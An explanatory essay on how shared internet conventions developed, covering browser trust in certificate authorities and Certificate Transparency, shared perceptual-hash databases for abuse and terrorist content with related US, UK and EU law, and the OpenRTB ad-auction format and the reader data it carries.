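When browser makers remove a CA, they also hurt the websites that bought its certificates, so a small CA is much easier to remove than a large one. In 2011 most browser makers dropped DigiNotar, a small Dutch company, within a week of learning that an intruder had used its systems to issue false certificates.

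### A breach at an audited company

The intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011 and on 1 July reached the servers that signed certificates. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security company Fox-IT, identified 531 false certificates. There may have been more, because the intruder controlled all eight signing servers and had altered the logs, which DigiNotar mostly kept on the same machines. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), lists google.com, facebook.com, the Tor Project and the CIA among the names on the certificates.

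In August someone used one of the false certificates, valid for any google.com address, to intercept connections in Iran. Many browsers check with the CA whether a certificate is still valid, so DigiNotar's servers recorded the internet addresses of users who had received the false one. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Most of the others seem to have belonged to services that hide a user's location. The number of people is less certain, since several can share an address and some old browsers did not make this check. The attacker could have read Gmail messages and copied login cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in.

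DigiNotar had discovered false certificates on 19 July, when its staff repaired an automatic test that compared certificates with office records. It cancelled the ones it knew about, thought it had contained the problem and did not make it public. On 28 August a Gmail user reported a Chrome warning on a Google support forum. Chrome had an extra check for Google's own sites, so it rejected a certificate that other browsers accepted. Iranians using those browsers would have seen no warning.

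PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) audited DigiNotar and issued a certificate, dated 1 November 2010 and valid for three years, confirming that DigiNotar's management system met the ETSI requirements, including those for EV certificates. Ten months later Prins reported that the company's public web servers ran outdated software, that the servers Fox-IT examined had no antivirus protection, and that a single weak password gave access to all the CA servers.

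Contributors to Mozilla's security list then debated the value of the audit. Schultze (2011), *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, opened with the question of whether Mozilla would keep accepting this auditor's reports, and Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson answered "TBD". Jean-Marc Desperrier thought that the criteria might have missed serious faults, DigiNotar might have hidden them, or the auditor might have done a bad job. Outsiders could not tell which, because CAs published only a short statement from the auditor. A former auditor who signed as iang saw a deeper mismatch between auditors, who estimate risk, and browsers, which either trust a CA or don't.

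### A public record of every certificate

In November 2011 two Google engineers, Ben Laurie and Adam Langley, proposed publishing every certificate, so that the owner of a domain could look for ones it had never ordered. The IETF published their design, *Certificate Transparency*, in 2013. It works in five steps:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a preliminary version to several logs, which are public lists that anyone can read.
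2. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set time, normally a day.
3. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate and signs it.
4. The browser checks the timestamps and rejects a certificate that has too few from logs its maker accepts.
5. Programs called monitors read each new entry and alert domain owners to certificates in their names.

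The log has to be append-only, meaning its operator can add entries but cannot remove or alter them without others noticing. Logs achieve this with a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. Suppose a log holds eight certificates with hashes h1 to h8. The operator joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives h12, h34, h56 and h78. Repeating this gives h1234 and h5678, and then a single root hash, which the operator signs.

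To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies only h4, h12 and h5678. The checker hashes the certificate to get h3, then computes:

- h34 from h3 and h4
- h1234 from h12 and h34
- the root from h1234 and h5678

If the result matches the signed root, the certificate is in the log. To fake a proof, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, and nobody knows how to do that with the hash function the logs use.

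The proof for a log of eight certificates needs three hashes because 8 is 2³, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For 2³⁰ certificates, about a billion, the proof needs 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 960 bytes, whereas a list of every certificate's hash would take more than 30 gigabytes.

A checker can use the same tree to detect whether the operator has rewritten old entries. Before the log above grew from four certificates to eight, its root was h1234. The operator supplies h5678, and the checker confirms that hashing h1234 with h5678 gives the new root. If the operator had swapped the second certificate, the result would not match. An operator could still show one log to a victim and another to everyone else, so monitors need to compare the signed roots they receive.

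In 2015, Google began requiring logging in Chrome for extended validation (EV) certificates. That September, the logs revealed that Symantec, which had bought VeriSign's certificate business, had issued test certificates for google.com without Google's permission. Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate from 1 June 2016, and extended the rule to all CAs for certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Apple introduced its own logging requirement that October, and Mozilla did so in 2025.

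An attacker who breaks into a CA today therefore also needs log timestamps, and getting them puts the false certificate on the public record, where someone still has to notice it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025.

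### Removing a CA without breaking websites

At the start of 2015 Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid website certificates, so browser makers could not quickly stop trusting them. In January 2017 a message on Mozilla's list pointed out questionable certificates from the company. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the investigation found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known about security problems there for some time. Google estimated that at least 30,000 certificates were affected, counting every one issued by the organisations that Symantec had failed to supervise. Symantec counted only 127 that had actually been issued wrongly and said they had harmed no one.

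Google and Mozilla had wanted to start rejecting Symantec's older certificates in 2017. After months of public debate Google settled on a longer schedule, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* sets out:

| Chrome version | Release | Symantec certificates that it newly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | March 2018 | Those issued from the old systems after 1 December 2017 |
| 66 | April 2018 | Those issued before 1 June 2016 |
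| 70 | October 2018 | All that remained from the old systems |

The June 2016 cut-off is when Symantec had to start logging every certificate it issued, so Chrome first rejected the certificates that outsiders were least able to check. Google also rolled out the final step over several weeks, starting with a small share of users, which gave site owners who had missed the notices time to react. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, and customers could get replacements there or from any other CA.

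*Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) describes problems between Entrust, one of the oldest CAs, and Mozilla and other root stores going back to 2020. Hours after that newsletter went out, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting Entrust's new certificates. In one case that year, Entrust had left a required link out of more than 26,000 EV certificates and then failed to cancel them by the deadline. Unlike DigiNotar's case, Entrust's did not involve a break-in. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. It requires a CA to offer Chrome's users value "that exceeds the risk of their continued inclusion", a test Google can apply without showing that anyone suffered harm.

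In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (Wilkinson, 2024), Entrust's chief executive was disappointed but conceded, "We understand what led us here." Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo the following year.

By then Google could use the logs to phase out a CA with less disruption. A CA writes the issue date on its own certificates and can falsify it. In 2016 Mozilla found that the Chinese CA WoSign had backdated certificates to evade a ban on an old hash function. Log timestamps come from other organisations, so Chrome could accept every Entrust certificate with a timestamp up to 11 November 2024 and reject later ones. Certificates could last at most 398 days, so the last accepted ones expired by mid-December 2025. Site owners only had to choose another CA at their next renewal.

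### Removals in 2025 and 2026

Google used the same method from 1 August 2025 against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and NetLock of Hungary. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* describes this as part of a familiar pattern. The reasons Google gave in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) repeat its reasons for acting against Entrust almost word for word.

Some removals involve no misconduct. Google now wants roots that serve only websites, and DigiCert told customers that Chrome was dropping three of its roots because they had also supported software signing. Certificates issued before 1 July 2026 kept working. Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA, said on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public incident tracker, that it would accept Chrome's phase-out from 30 September 2026 without asking for an exemption.

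The Indian CA eMudhra presented a more urgent problem. On 17 October 2026 a researcher named Wayne told browser makers that eMudhra had generated eight intermediate keys with too little randomness. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that anyone could work out the private keys and forge a certificate for any website. Wayne proved this by signing the message "We have a problem here" with all eight keys, and anyone can check the signatures at *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026).

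Jackson writes in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59. Google blocked them the same day, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th. In 2011, forty days passed between DigiNotar's discovery and the Iranian user's post. The later response was faster in large part because Wayne went straight to the browser makers, while DigiNotar had kept its discovery quiet.

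According to Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs*, six of the eight keys could sign for websites, and each of the six had two certificates, one leading to eMudhra's own root and the other to a Sectigo root. Removing eMudhra's root would have left the keys trusted through Sectigo's, and removing Sectigo's would have broken the sites of customers who had nothing to do with eMudhra. Browser makers therefore blocked the individual certificates or keys. Other software was slower to reject them, and some command-line tools on Apple's own computers accepted the certificates until Apple updated the tools.

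eMudhra announced that it would leave the global website certificate business. Google still cut off its remaining root, for certificates with a log timestamp after 16 November 2026. The Chrome Root Program, in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, explained that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that its other keys were safe.

### Who decides how long a certificate lasts

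CAs defeated a 2019 ballot to shorten certificate lifetimes, but Apple imposed a shorter limit the next year. In February 2020 it announced that its devices would reject certificates issued from 1 September onward if they were valid for more than 398 days. Websites needed certificates that iPhones would accept, so CAs had to comply. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit, and the CA/Browser Forum wrote it into the Baseline Requirements that summer.

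Apple proposed the next reduction as a ballot, SC-081. It passed in April 2025 with 25 CAs in favour, none against and five abstaining, and all four browser makers voted yes.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Renewals a year, if the owner renews after two-thirds of the lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2020 | 398 days | 1.4 |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 2.7 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 5.5 |
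| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 11.6 |

The 47-day limit is the sum of a 31-day month, half a month (15 days) and one spare day. The main argument for short lifetimes is that a thief who steals a website's private key can use it until the certificate expires, because browsers do not reliably detect that a CA has cancelled the certificate. If thefts happen at random times, a thief can use the key for half the certificate's lifetime on average, which is 199 days under the 398-day limit and less than 24 days under the 47-day limit. Short lifetimes help less when someone has a CA's key, as in the eMudhra case, because that person can sign new certificates.

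CAs have changed their position since 2019, probably in part because Apple showed that a "no" vote would not protect them. Renewal had also become much easier. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA, has issued free 90-day certificates since 2015 through software that renews them automatically, so many sites were already renewing short certificates this way.

The 200-day limit took effect on 15 March 2026 as planned. It tested little at first, because older certificates kept their 398-day lifetimes and the first 200-day certificates did not expire until 1 October. ReadyStack's *TLS Cert Lifetime Lint*, a commercial tool, searches companies' files for settings that still assume longer lifetimes. In September, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000* on a study of the costs by DigiCert, which sells certificate management and benefits from concern about failures.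 More trouble is likely by April 2027, when the last 398-day certificates will expire and the limit will already have fallen to 100 days.

The installed base includes renewal intervals that administrators wrote into scripts years ago. In *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026), Let's Encrypt advises users to search their scripts for 83, 80 and 60. A script that renews on day 83 would leave a site with an expired 64-day certificate for 19 days. Let's Encrypt plans to reduce lifetimes to 45 days in 2028, and its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) notes that all public CAs will have to make similar cuts.

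Google also continues to set technical rules for Chrome itself. In December 2026, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* that Google intends to reject certificates that depend on a common type of CA key, ECDSA P-256, from 15 March 2027. Site owners had a little over three months to check their certificates and replace any affected.

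### The European Union's attempt to overrule the lists

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla are all American, and a CA that they remove has no regulator to appeal to. In 2021 the European Commission proposed a revision of eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identity and signatures. Article 45 would require browsers to recognise "qualified" website certificates, which name the company or person behind a site and are issued by CAs that national supervisors have approved. The Commission wanted people to be able to see who ran a website, and browser makers had by then stopped displaying similar information from EV certificates.

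In November 2023 several hundred security researchers signed an open letter against the nearly final text. They objected that a CA approved by any one EU government could vouch for any website, and that browser makers could not remove it without that government's permission. The text also barred browser makers from adding their own security requirements, which might have included compulsory logging. A government with influence over such a CA could then have intercepted traffic as the attacker in Iran did, with less chance of detection. Supporters answered that the article's purpose was to show identity and had nothing to do with surveillance.

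The final regulation, in force since 20 May 2024, kept the duties to recognise qualified certificates and display the owner's identity, as well as the ban on extra requirements. But a recital, an explanatory paragraph that guides how courts read the law, leaves browser makers free to secure web traffic "with the technology they consider most appropriate". On that reading, a browser can display the identity from a qualified certificate and still require an ordinary certificate, from a CA on its maker's list, to encrypt the connection.

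Under a new Article 45a, a browser maker with "substantiated concerns" about a security breach affecting particular certificates may act at once, but must notify the Commission and the national supervisor in writing. If the supervisor investigates and lets the certificates keep their qualified status, it asks the browser maker to lift the measures. The block on eMudhra's keys would easily have met the test for acting at once. Google's case against Entrust would fit less well, because it rested on years of poor conduct rather than a breach.

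DigiNotar had state approval too. It issued certificates for Dutch government services, and Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for a week at the government's request so that those services would not suddenly stop working. The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar* concluded that the government had to do much better at protecting its digital communication with citizens. The Dutch telecommunications regulator ended DigiNotar's registration as a provider of legally recognised signatures on 14 September 2011, eleven days after the government and most browser makers stopped trusting the company.

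## Image hashing from 2009 to 2026: shared databases of forbidden content

Since 2009, technology companies have shared lists of images that their services should reject. The first lists covered child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and companies began using them although no law required it. The lists hold short codes instead of pictures, and hardly anyone outside can check what is on them, whereas anyone can read the list of certificate authorities that a browser trusts.

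### How PhotoDNA compares two pictures

When a user uploads a photo, the service computes a hash from it and looks it up in a database. The kind of hash determines which copies the service finds. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, also used to protect certificates, changes completely if the file changes at all. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A service that relies on such hashes recognises only exact copies, but a photo usually changes a little each time someone saves or forwards it.

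A perceptual hash stays nearly the same as long as the picture looks nearly the same. The best known is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed in 2009 with Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College. Microsoft has never published the full method, but Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, reconstructs it from what its makers have disclosed:

1. The program turns the picture grey and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels.
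2. It divides the small picture into 36 overlapping blocks of 6 by 6 pixels.
3. In each block it measures how much the brightness rises and falls, from side to side and from top to bottom. This gives four numbers between 0 and 255.
4. It stores the 144 numbers in order, and they are the hash.

To compare two hashes, the program subtracts each number in one from the matching number in the other, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. Suppose a hash had only four numbers and the database held (12, 200, 40, 90). A compressed copy of the same picture might give (14, 197, 40, 96). The differences are 2, 3, 0 and 6, their squares add up to 49, and the distance is 7. An unrelated picture with the hash (180, 20, 70, 10) is about 261 away. If the service sets its threshold at 50, it treats the compressed copy as a match and ignores the unrelated picture.

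Steinebach knows of no official threshold, so each user of PhotoDNA has to choose one. A low threshold misses altered copies, and a high one matches different pictures. In his test on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, PhotoDNA handled compression very well and cropping much less well. He did not cover deliberate attacks, but other researchers have shown that people can alter a picture so that its hash moves away from the original's or towards another picture's.

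*Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, explains that perceptual hashing also compares only the images themselves. The method may match similar pictures of different things, and it will miss a new photograph of something already in the database. A database can therefore slow the spread of known material, but it does not help with an image that nobody has reported yet.

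### False matches at a billion images a day

If a service checks a billion images a day and one harmless image in ten million matches by mistake, it gets 100 false matches a day. The share of matches that are false depends on how many forbidden images users upload. If users upload 900 and the system catches them all, nine matches in ten are correct. If they upload only 10, 100 of the 110 matches are false, even though the hash is just as accurate. A person should therefore check each match before the service reports it to the police.

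The published error rates are much lower than this assumed one. In 2023 the European Commission put PhotoDNA's rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, which would mean at most one false match every 50 days for the same service. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace this number to a 2019 report in which Farid did not explain how he got it. The Commission's wording does not make clear whether the rate applies to each image or to each comparison with one database entry. If it applies to each comparison, a database of a million hashes would produce up to 20,000 false matches a day.

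Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also tested PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, a function Apple designed for a 2021 plan to check photos on users' own devices. Apple withdrew the plan after criticism. Using ordinary, unmanipulated photographs, they found different pictures with identical NeuralHash values, and different pictures whose PhotoDNA hashes were close enough to count as matches. Finding these took far fewer attempts than it would have if the hashes behaved like random codes, especially among photos of faces. Apple reproduced all of their results, and Microsoft is discussing the faults with them. The results make the one-in-50-billion estimate hard to rely on, but the tests used public photo collections, so they cannot show how often a real service, with its own threshold and staff, accuses an innocent person.

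### Lists that two nonprofits keep

The main CSAM lists belong to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain. Their analysts look at reported images, decide which are illegal and add the hashes of those images to the lists. A company that uses the lists does not have to make these decisions or employ people to look at such images all day. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) reports that Facebook began using PhotoDNA in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016. By 2023 more than 150 organisations used it.

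Farid thinks this was too slow. He says that services funded by advertising want as many users as possible for as long as possible, and that companies feared that showing they could remove CSAM efficiently would leave them no excuse for tolerating other kinds of abuse. Farid is not neutral about his own invention, but governments did soon ask for more.

The lists become more useful as more companies take part, because all of them can block an image that one service reports. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* records 317,101 images and videos added to its list that year.

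As more companies adopt the hash function, it becomes harder to replace. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that the owner of a database may be unable to move it from one hash function to another. A company cannot turn its stored hashes back into pictures, so someone has to compute new hashes from the originals, which very few organisations may lawfully keep. If Microsoft repaired PhotoDNA in a way that changed the hashes it produces, every company using it would need new lists from NCMEC and the IWF before it could switch.

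### Why American law leaves scanning to companies

American law requires a company that finds CSAM on its service to report it to NCMEC, but the same statute says the company does not have to look for it. The Fourth Amendment is a large part of the reason. It usually requires the government to get a warrant before reading someone's messages, but it does not restrict a company that searches its own servers on its own initiative. If Congress ordered every service to scan, defendants could argue that the companies had become agents of the government and had searched without a warrant. Judges might then throw out the evidence, so a duty to scan could make offenders harder to convict.

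*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) showed how close the existing system comes to this line. AOL's filter stopped an email because the hash of one of its four attached images matched a known one. AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four attachments. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, held that NCMEC was a governmental entity or at least the government's agent, and that its analyst had carried out a search because she learned more than AOL's match had revealed. Courts later allowed the evidence against Ackerman anyway, finding that NCMEC had acted in good faith.

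Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether police need a warrant to open files that matched by hash but that no company employee had looked at. The Fifth Circuit ruled in 2018 that they did not, and the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2021 that they did. Whether a moderator looked at a picture can therefore affect a criminal trial, although no law requires the company to have moderators.

### From abuse images to terrorism

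In 2016 governments wanted technology companies to use the same hashing method against terrorist propaganda. The companies hesitated, and their executives pointed out that people disagree far more about what counts as terrorism than about what counts as child sexual abuse imagery. One executive told a reporter that once governments heard of a central database "they would all come knocking". But after the attacks in Paris and Brussels, European legislators threatened to pass a law unless the companies took "voluntary" measures. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes. The following year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which later took over the database.

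At first the database covered images and videos made by groups on the United Nations Security Council's sanctions list. In March 2019 a man attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. He belonged to no listed group, so the criteria did not cover his video. GIFCT's members added more than 800 hashes of the footage. The forum then widened its criteria to include recordings that attackers make of their own violence, and after a review in 2021 it added attackers' manifestos and links to pages that host such material. GIFCT says the wider scope helps to correct a general bias in counterterrorism towards Islamist extremism.

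GIFCT members add hashes to the shared database with labels for the type of content, the group behind it and the behaviour it shows. Other members check uploads against the database and can record that they disagree with a label. GIFCT does not tell members what to do with a match, so one service may delete a video that another leaves up.

According to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024*, the database grew that year to 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports a record seven new members: Anthropic, GitHub, Roblox, SoundCloud, Snap, TikTok and 4D Hype. Anthropic's membership shows how far GIFCT has spread beyond social media. GIFCT activated its incident response, which helps members deal with the online side of an attack, 14 times in 2025, up from seven in 2024.

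### The content cartel argument

Douek uses the term "content cartels" for arrangements in which platforms remove material or people together without adequate oversight. She accepts that platforms sometimes need to cooperate. When the messaging app Telegram purged accounts linked to the Islamic State, their users moved to a service called Riot, and when Riot acted they moved to TamTam. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by one man in Poland, became popular with the group's propagandists. He could have removed everything in Arabic, but joining GIFCT gave him a way to find the propaganda itself.

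Her objection is that a shared database can spread one company's mistake. If a company wrongly classifies a video as terrorist propaganda, the error normally affects only its own service. But if the company adds the video's hash to the shared database, other members may remove the video too, and the person who posted it may never learn which company classified it.

Such errors are common enough to worry about. YouTube has deleted more than 100,000 videos belonging to the Syrian Archive, a group that preserves evidence of human rights abuses. In April 2019 a French police unit demanded that the Internet Archive remove over 500 addresses as terrorist propaganda. One held the Project Gutenberg collection of out-of-copyright books, and another held a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings. Neither case proves a fault in GIFCT's database, but outsiders would have great difficulty finding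 one. Even with the 800 hashes from Christchurch, nobody outside could see whether they included news reports or what share of the circulating versions they covered.

Douek also expected the model to spread. She traces a pattern in which people first object to a shared system, then accept it because the harm is serious and the scope narrow, and later use it as a precedent for something broader. By 2020, people had proposed similar cooperation against foreign influence campaigns, deepfakes and hate speech.

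GIFCT has responded to such criticism mostly by describing and revising its procedures. It publishes its criteria for inclusion and an annual transparency report, and it stresses that members share no user data and keep their own policies. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* says that a working group and START, an American research consortium on terrorism, recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, which GIFCT planned to carry out during 2025. Outsiders can read the criteria but cannot check whether a particular entry meets them, and members get feedback only from other members.

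A list of this kind is hard to audit. A hash is not a readable copy of the picture, so an auditor who received all 408,000 entries could not tell what most of them showed without the original files. If GIFCT published those files, it would be distributing propaganda. Publishing the hashes would also let uploaders test which altered versions get through. Public logs work for certificates because every visitor to a website is supposed to see its certificate anyway.

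A confidential list can still be audited. In 2023 NCMEC had an outside company, Concentrix, examine the images and videos behind its list, and Concentrix confirmed that 99.99% of them were CSAM. An auditor of GIFCT's list would need to agree with its members about what counts as glorifying terrorism, which is far more disputed. People sometimes disagree about child abuse images too. In 2008 the IWF listed a Scorpions album cover, and British internet providers blocked the Wikipedia article that showed it. Their filters also stopped most British users from editing any page on Wikipedia until the IWF withdrew the entry.

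### Britain and the United States write matching into law

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content, and Ofcom writes codes of practice that set out how. The first codes on illegal content took effect in March 2025. They recommend that large services use perceptual hash matching to detect CSAM if their risk of such images is medium or high. They recommend the same for many smaller services if the risk is high, including file-sharing sites of any size.

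The law treats a company that follows the code as having met its duty. A company may use another method, but it must show that the method is good enough. If it falls short, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Few companies have much reason to take that risk when the lists and software already exist. This made the convention close to compulsory in Britain, though the code does not cover private messages.

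This gives Ofcom an interest in the quality of the databases. Ofcom had already noted in *Perceptual hashing technology* that users of the method have to trust databases that may be difficult to scrutinise. In June 2025 it proposed extending hash matching to terrorist content and to intimate images shared without consent. The British rules would then follow much the same path that Douek describes.

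The United States took a different approach to intimate images with the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish such images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The Act doesn't mention hashing, but a large service has hardly any other way to find copies. A cryptographic hash would find only exact copies, and a court may have to decide whether a recompressed copy also counts as identical. The duty starts with a victim's request, so Congress did not have to order companies to search everybody's uploads.

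### The European permission that lapsed

Companies need legal permission to scan private messages in the European Union. The ePrivacy Directive, an EU directive on confidentiality, has applied to messaging and webmail services since December 2020, which put the legality of their existing scanning in doubt. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption for voluntary detection of child sexual abuse, and it later extended the exemption to 3 April 2026.

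On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the exemption again, as eucrim's *CSAM Regulation* reports, and it expired. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced that they would continue voluntary measures, according to apd.cat's *100% of providers lose legal protection to scan messages* (2026). These companies were evidently reluctant to give up detection even without the exemption, a sign that the convention was firmly established.

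Parliament approved a new exemption on 9 July after excluding communications "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". (End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message.) Tomas Rudl of the German news site netzpolitik.org, in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026), attributes the exemption's passage to a political manoeuvre by Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola. EU governments adopted the text on 23 July. In a statement in the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), France objected that the encryption clause was very broad, but agreed so that companies could start sending reports again.

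The new regulation, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), permits scanning until 3 April 2028 but does not require it. Companies that scan must have a person confirm newly detected images and suspected attempts to groom children before reporting them, and must give users a way to complain. They must also publish the number and rate of false matches for each technology they use, on a standard form, first within six months and then every January. If companies complete the form properly, the public will have better evidence of how often matching fails than an unexplained estimate from 2019.

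The EU has been negotiating a permanent law since May 2022, when the Commission proposed letting authorities order services, including end-to-end encrypted ones, to scan content. The EU institutions have provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out. They still disagree about the rest, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament would allow searches for known images only, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. Under Parliament's version, companies could still use hash lists but could no longer routinely check every unencrypted message against them. Negotiators are due to meet on 8 December 2026, and if they fail to agree, the temporary permission continues until April 2028.

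## Ad auctions from 2010 to 2026: a message format that fixed what is shared about each reader

Companies that buy and sell ads created a common format for ad auctions in 2010 because it saved them engineering work. Nobody outside the advertising business had asked for one, whereas governments had pressed technology companies to widen their hash lists. The format, OpenRTB, is named after real-time bidding, in which a single ad slot is auctioned while the page loads. The industry has since added a good deal to the format and removed very little, and the same is true of the information it carries about the person reading the page.

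### Six companies and a block list

By the late 2000s several exchanges, including Google's AdX, were auctioning ad slots one at a time. Each had its own interface, according to the trade publication PPC Land, so a company that bid on behalf of advertisers had to write new software for every exchange it used. Linking twenty exchanges to fifty bidders would take up to 1,000 separate connections. With a shared format, each of the 70 companies writes its software once.

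In November 2010 three companies that bid for advertisers (DataXu, MediaMath and Turn) and three that sell ad slots for publishers (Admeld, PubMatic and the Rubicon Project) began a pilot. In December they published a format for block lists, which name the advertisers a publisher refuses to carry, such as its direct competitors. The industry liked the format, and the mobile ad company Nexage proposed one for the bids themselves. By June 2011 a single document, OpenRTB 2.0, covered websites, mobile apps and video.

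Google did not take part. When the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the online ad industry's trade association, announced at a public meeting that it would take over the group's work, people there criticised Google for withholding its support, according to Digiday's *RTB Standard Pushes Ahead*. Scott Spencer, a Google product manager, replied that Google favoured open standards but wanted the best protocol, and that nobody had invited it to a meeting before. Commercial interests probably explain Google's absence at least as much as those reasons do. Google was building a system that covered every step between advertiser and publisher, and the smaller firms wanted a common format before Google could impose its own. AppNexus, another important auction company, had joined the group and then dropped out.

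The consortium became a working group of the IAB's committee for ad networks and exchanges, according to the IAB's *Real-Time Bidding (RTB) Project*. In January 2012 the IAB adopted the format as a standard because so much of the industry was already using it. The OpenRTB community kept control of the technical content, according to the history in *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.4* (2016) from IAB Tech Lab, the IAB's standards organisation. The specification describes the aim as a common language for buyers and sellers, with no intent "to regulate exactly how each business operates".

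### One auction, step by step

1. A reader opens a page, and code in the page asks an exchange for an ad.
2. The exchange writes a bid request that describes the slot, the page, the device and the reader, and sends it to many bidders at once.
3. Each bidder works out what the slot is worth to one of its advertisers and returns a price. It often has about a tenth of a second. Google's exchange waits between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds, depending on the kind of ad and auction, and discards later answers.
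4. The exchange picks a winner and notifies it.
5. The reader's browser loads the winning ad.

Prices are per thousand showings, so a bid of $5 offers half a cent for this one. Here is a shortened bid request with invented values:

```
{
  "id": "a7f3",
  "imp": [{"id": "1", "banner": {"w": 300, "h": 250}, "bidfloor": 0.50}],
  "site": {"page": "https://news.example/living-with-diabetes"},
  "device": {
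    "ua": "Mozilla/5.0 (iPhone; CPU iPhone OS 18_5 like Mac OS X)",
    "ip": "203.0.113.45",
    "geo": {"lat": 51.51, "lon": -0.13}
  },
  "user": {"id": "u-58213", "buyeruid": "9c41e0"},
  "at": 1,
  "tmax": 120
}
```

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| imp | The slot for sale: a banner of 300 by 250 pixels, for at least $0.50 |
| page | The address of the page, which here suggests an illness |
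| ua | The type of browser and device |
| ip | The device's internet address, which gives a rough location |
| geo | Latitude and longitude, here to within about a kilometre |
| id (under user) | The exchange's own code for the reader |
| buyeruid | The code by which this particular bidder knows the same reader |
| at | The pricing rule: 1 for first price, 2 for second price |
| tmax | The time limit in milliseconds |

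The exchange and the bidder usually link their codes for a reader in advance by matching the cookies each has stored in the reader's browser. The bidder can then look the reader up in its own records and find, for example, that the same person was shopping for running shoes yesterday. Mobile apps often send the phone's advertising ID, which is the same across apps and so needs no matching.

OpenRTB requires only an ID and at least one ad slot. It marks the device and user fields as "recommended", a label it gives to optional fields that matter to business. A publisher may leave out the reader's code, but bidders who cannot recognise a reader tend to offer less. Estimates of how much less differ widely. Google, which earns money from targeted ads, ran an experiment with 500 large publishers in 2019 and found that their revenue fell by 52% on average when it disabled the cookies that follow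 readers across sites. Three academic economists who studied a large American media company that year found a difference of about 4%.

### Losing bidders receive the data too

An exchange must send the bid request before it knows who will win. If it invites 100 bidders, 99 receive the reader's details and show no ad. The format has no way to take the details back, so the exchange depends on contracts that limit what losing bidders may keep. A company could join auctions mainly to collect data without the reader noticing. The format has a field for Do Not Track, a browser privacy signal, but a bidder can ignore it.

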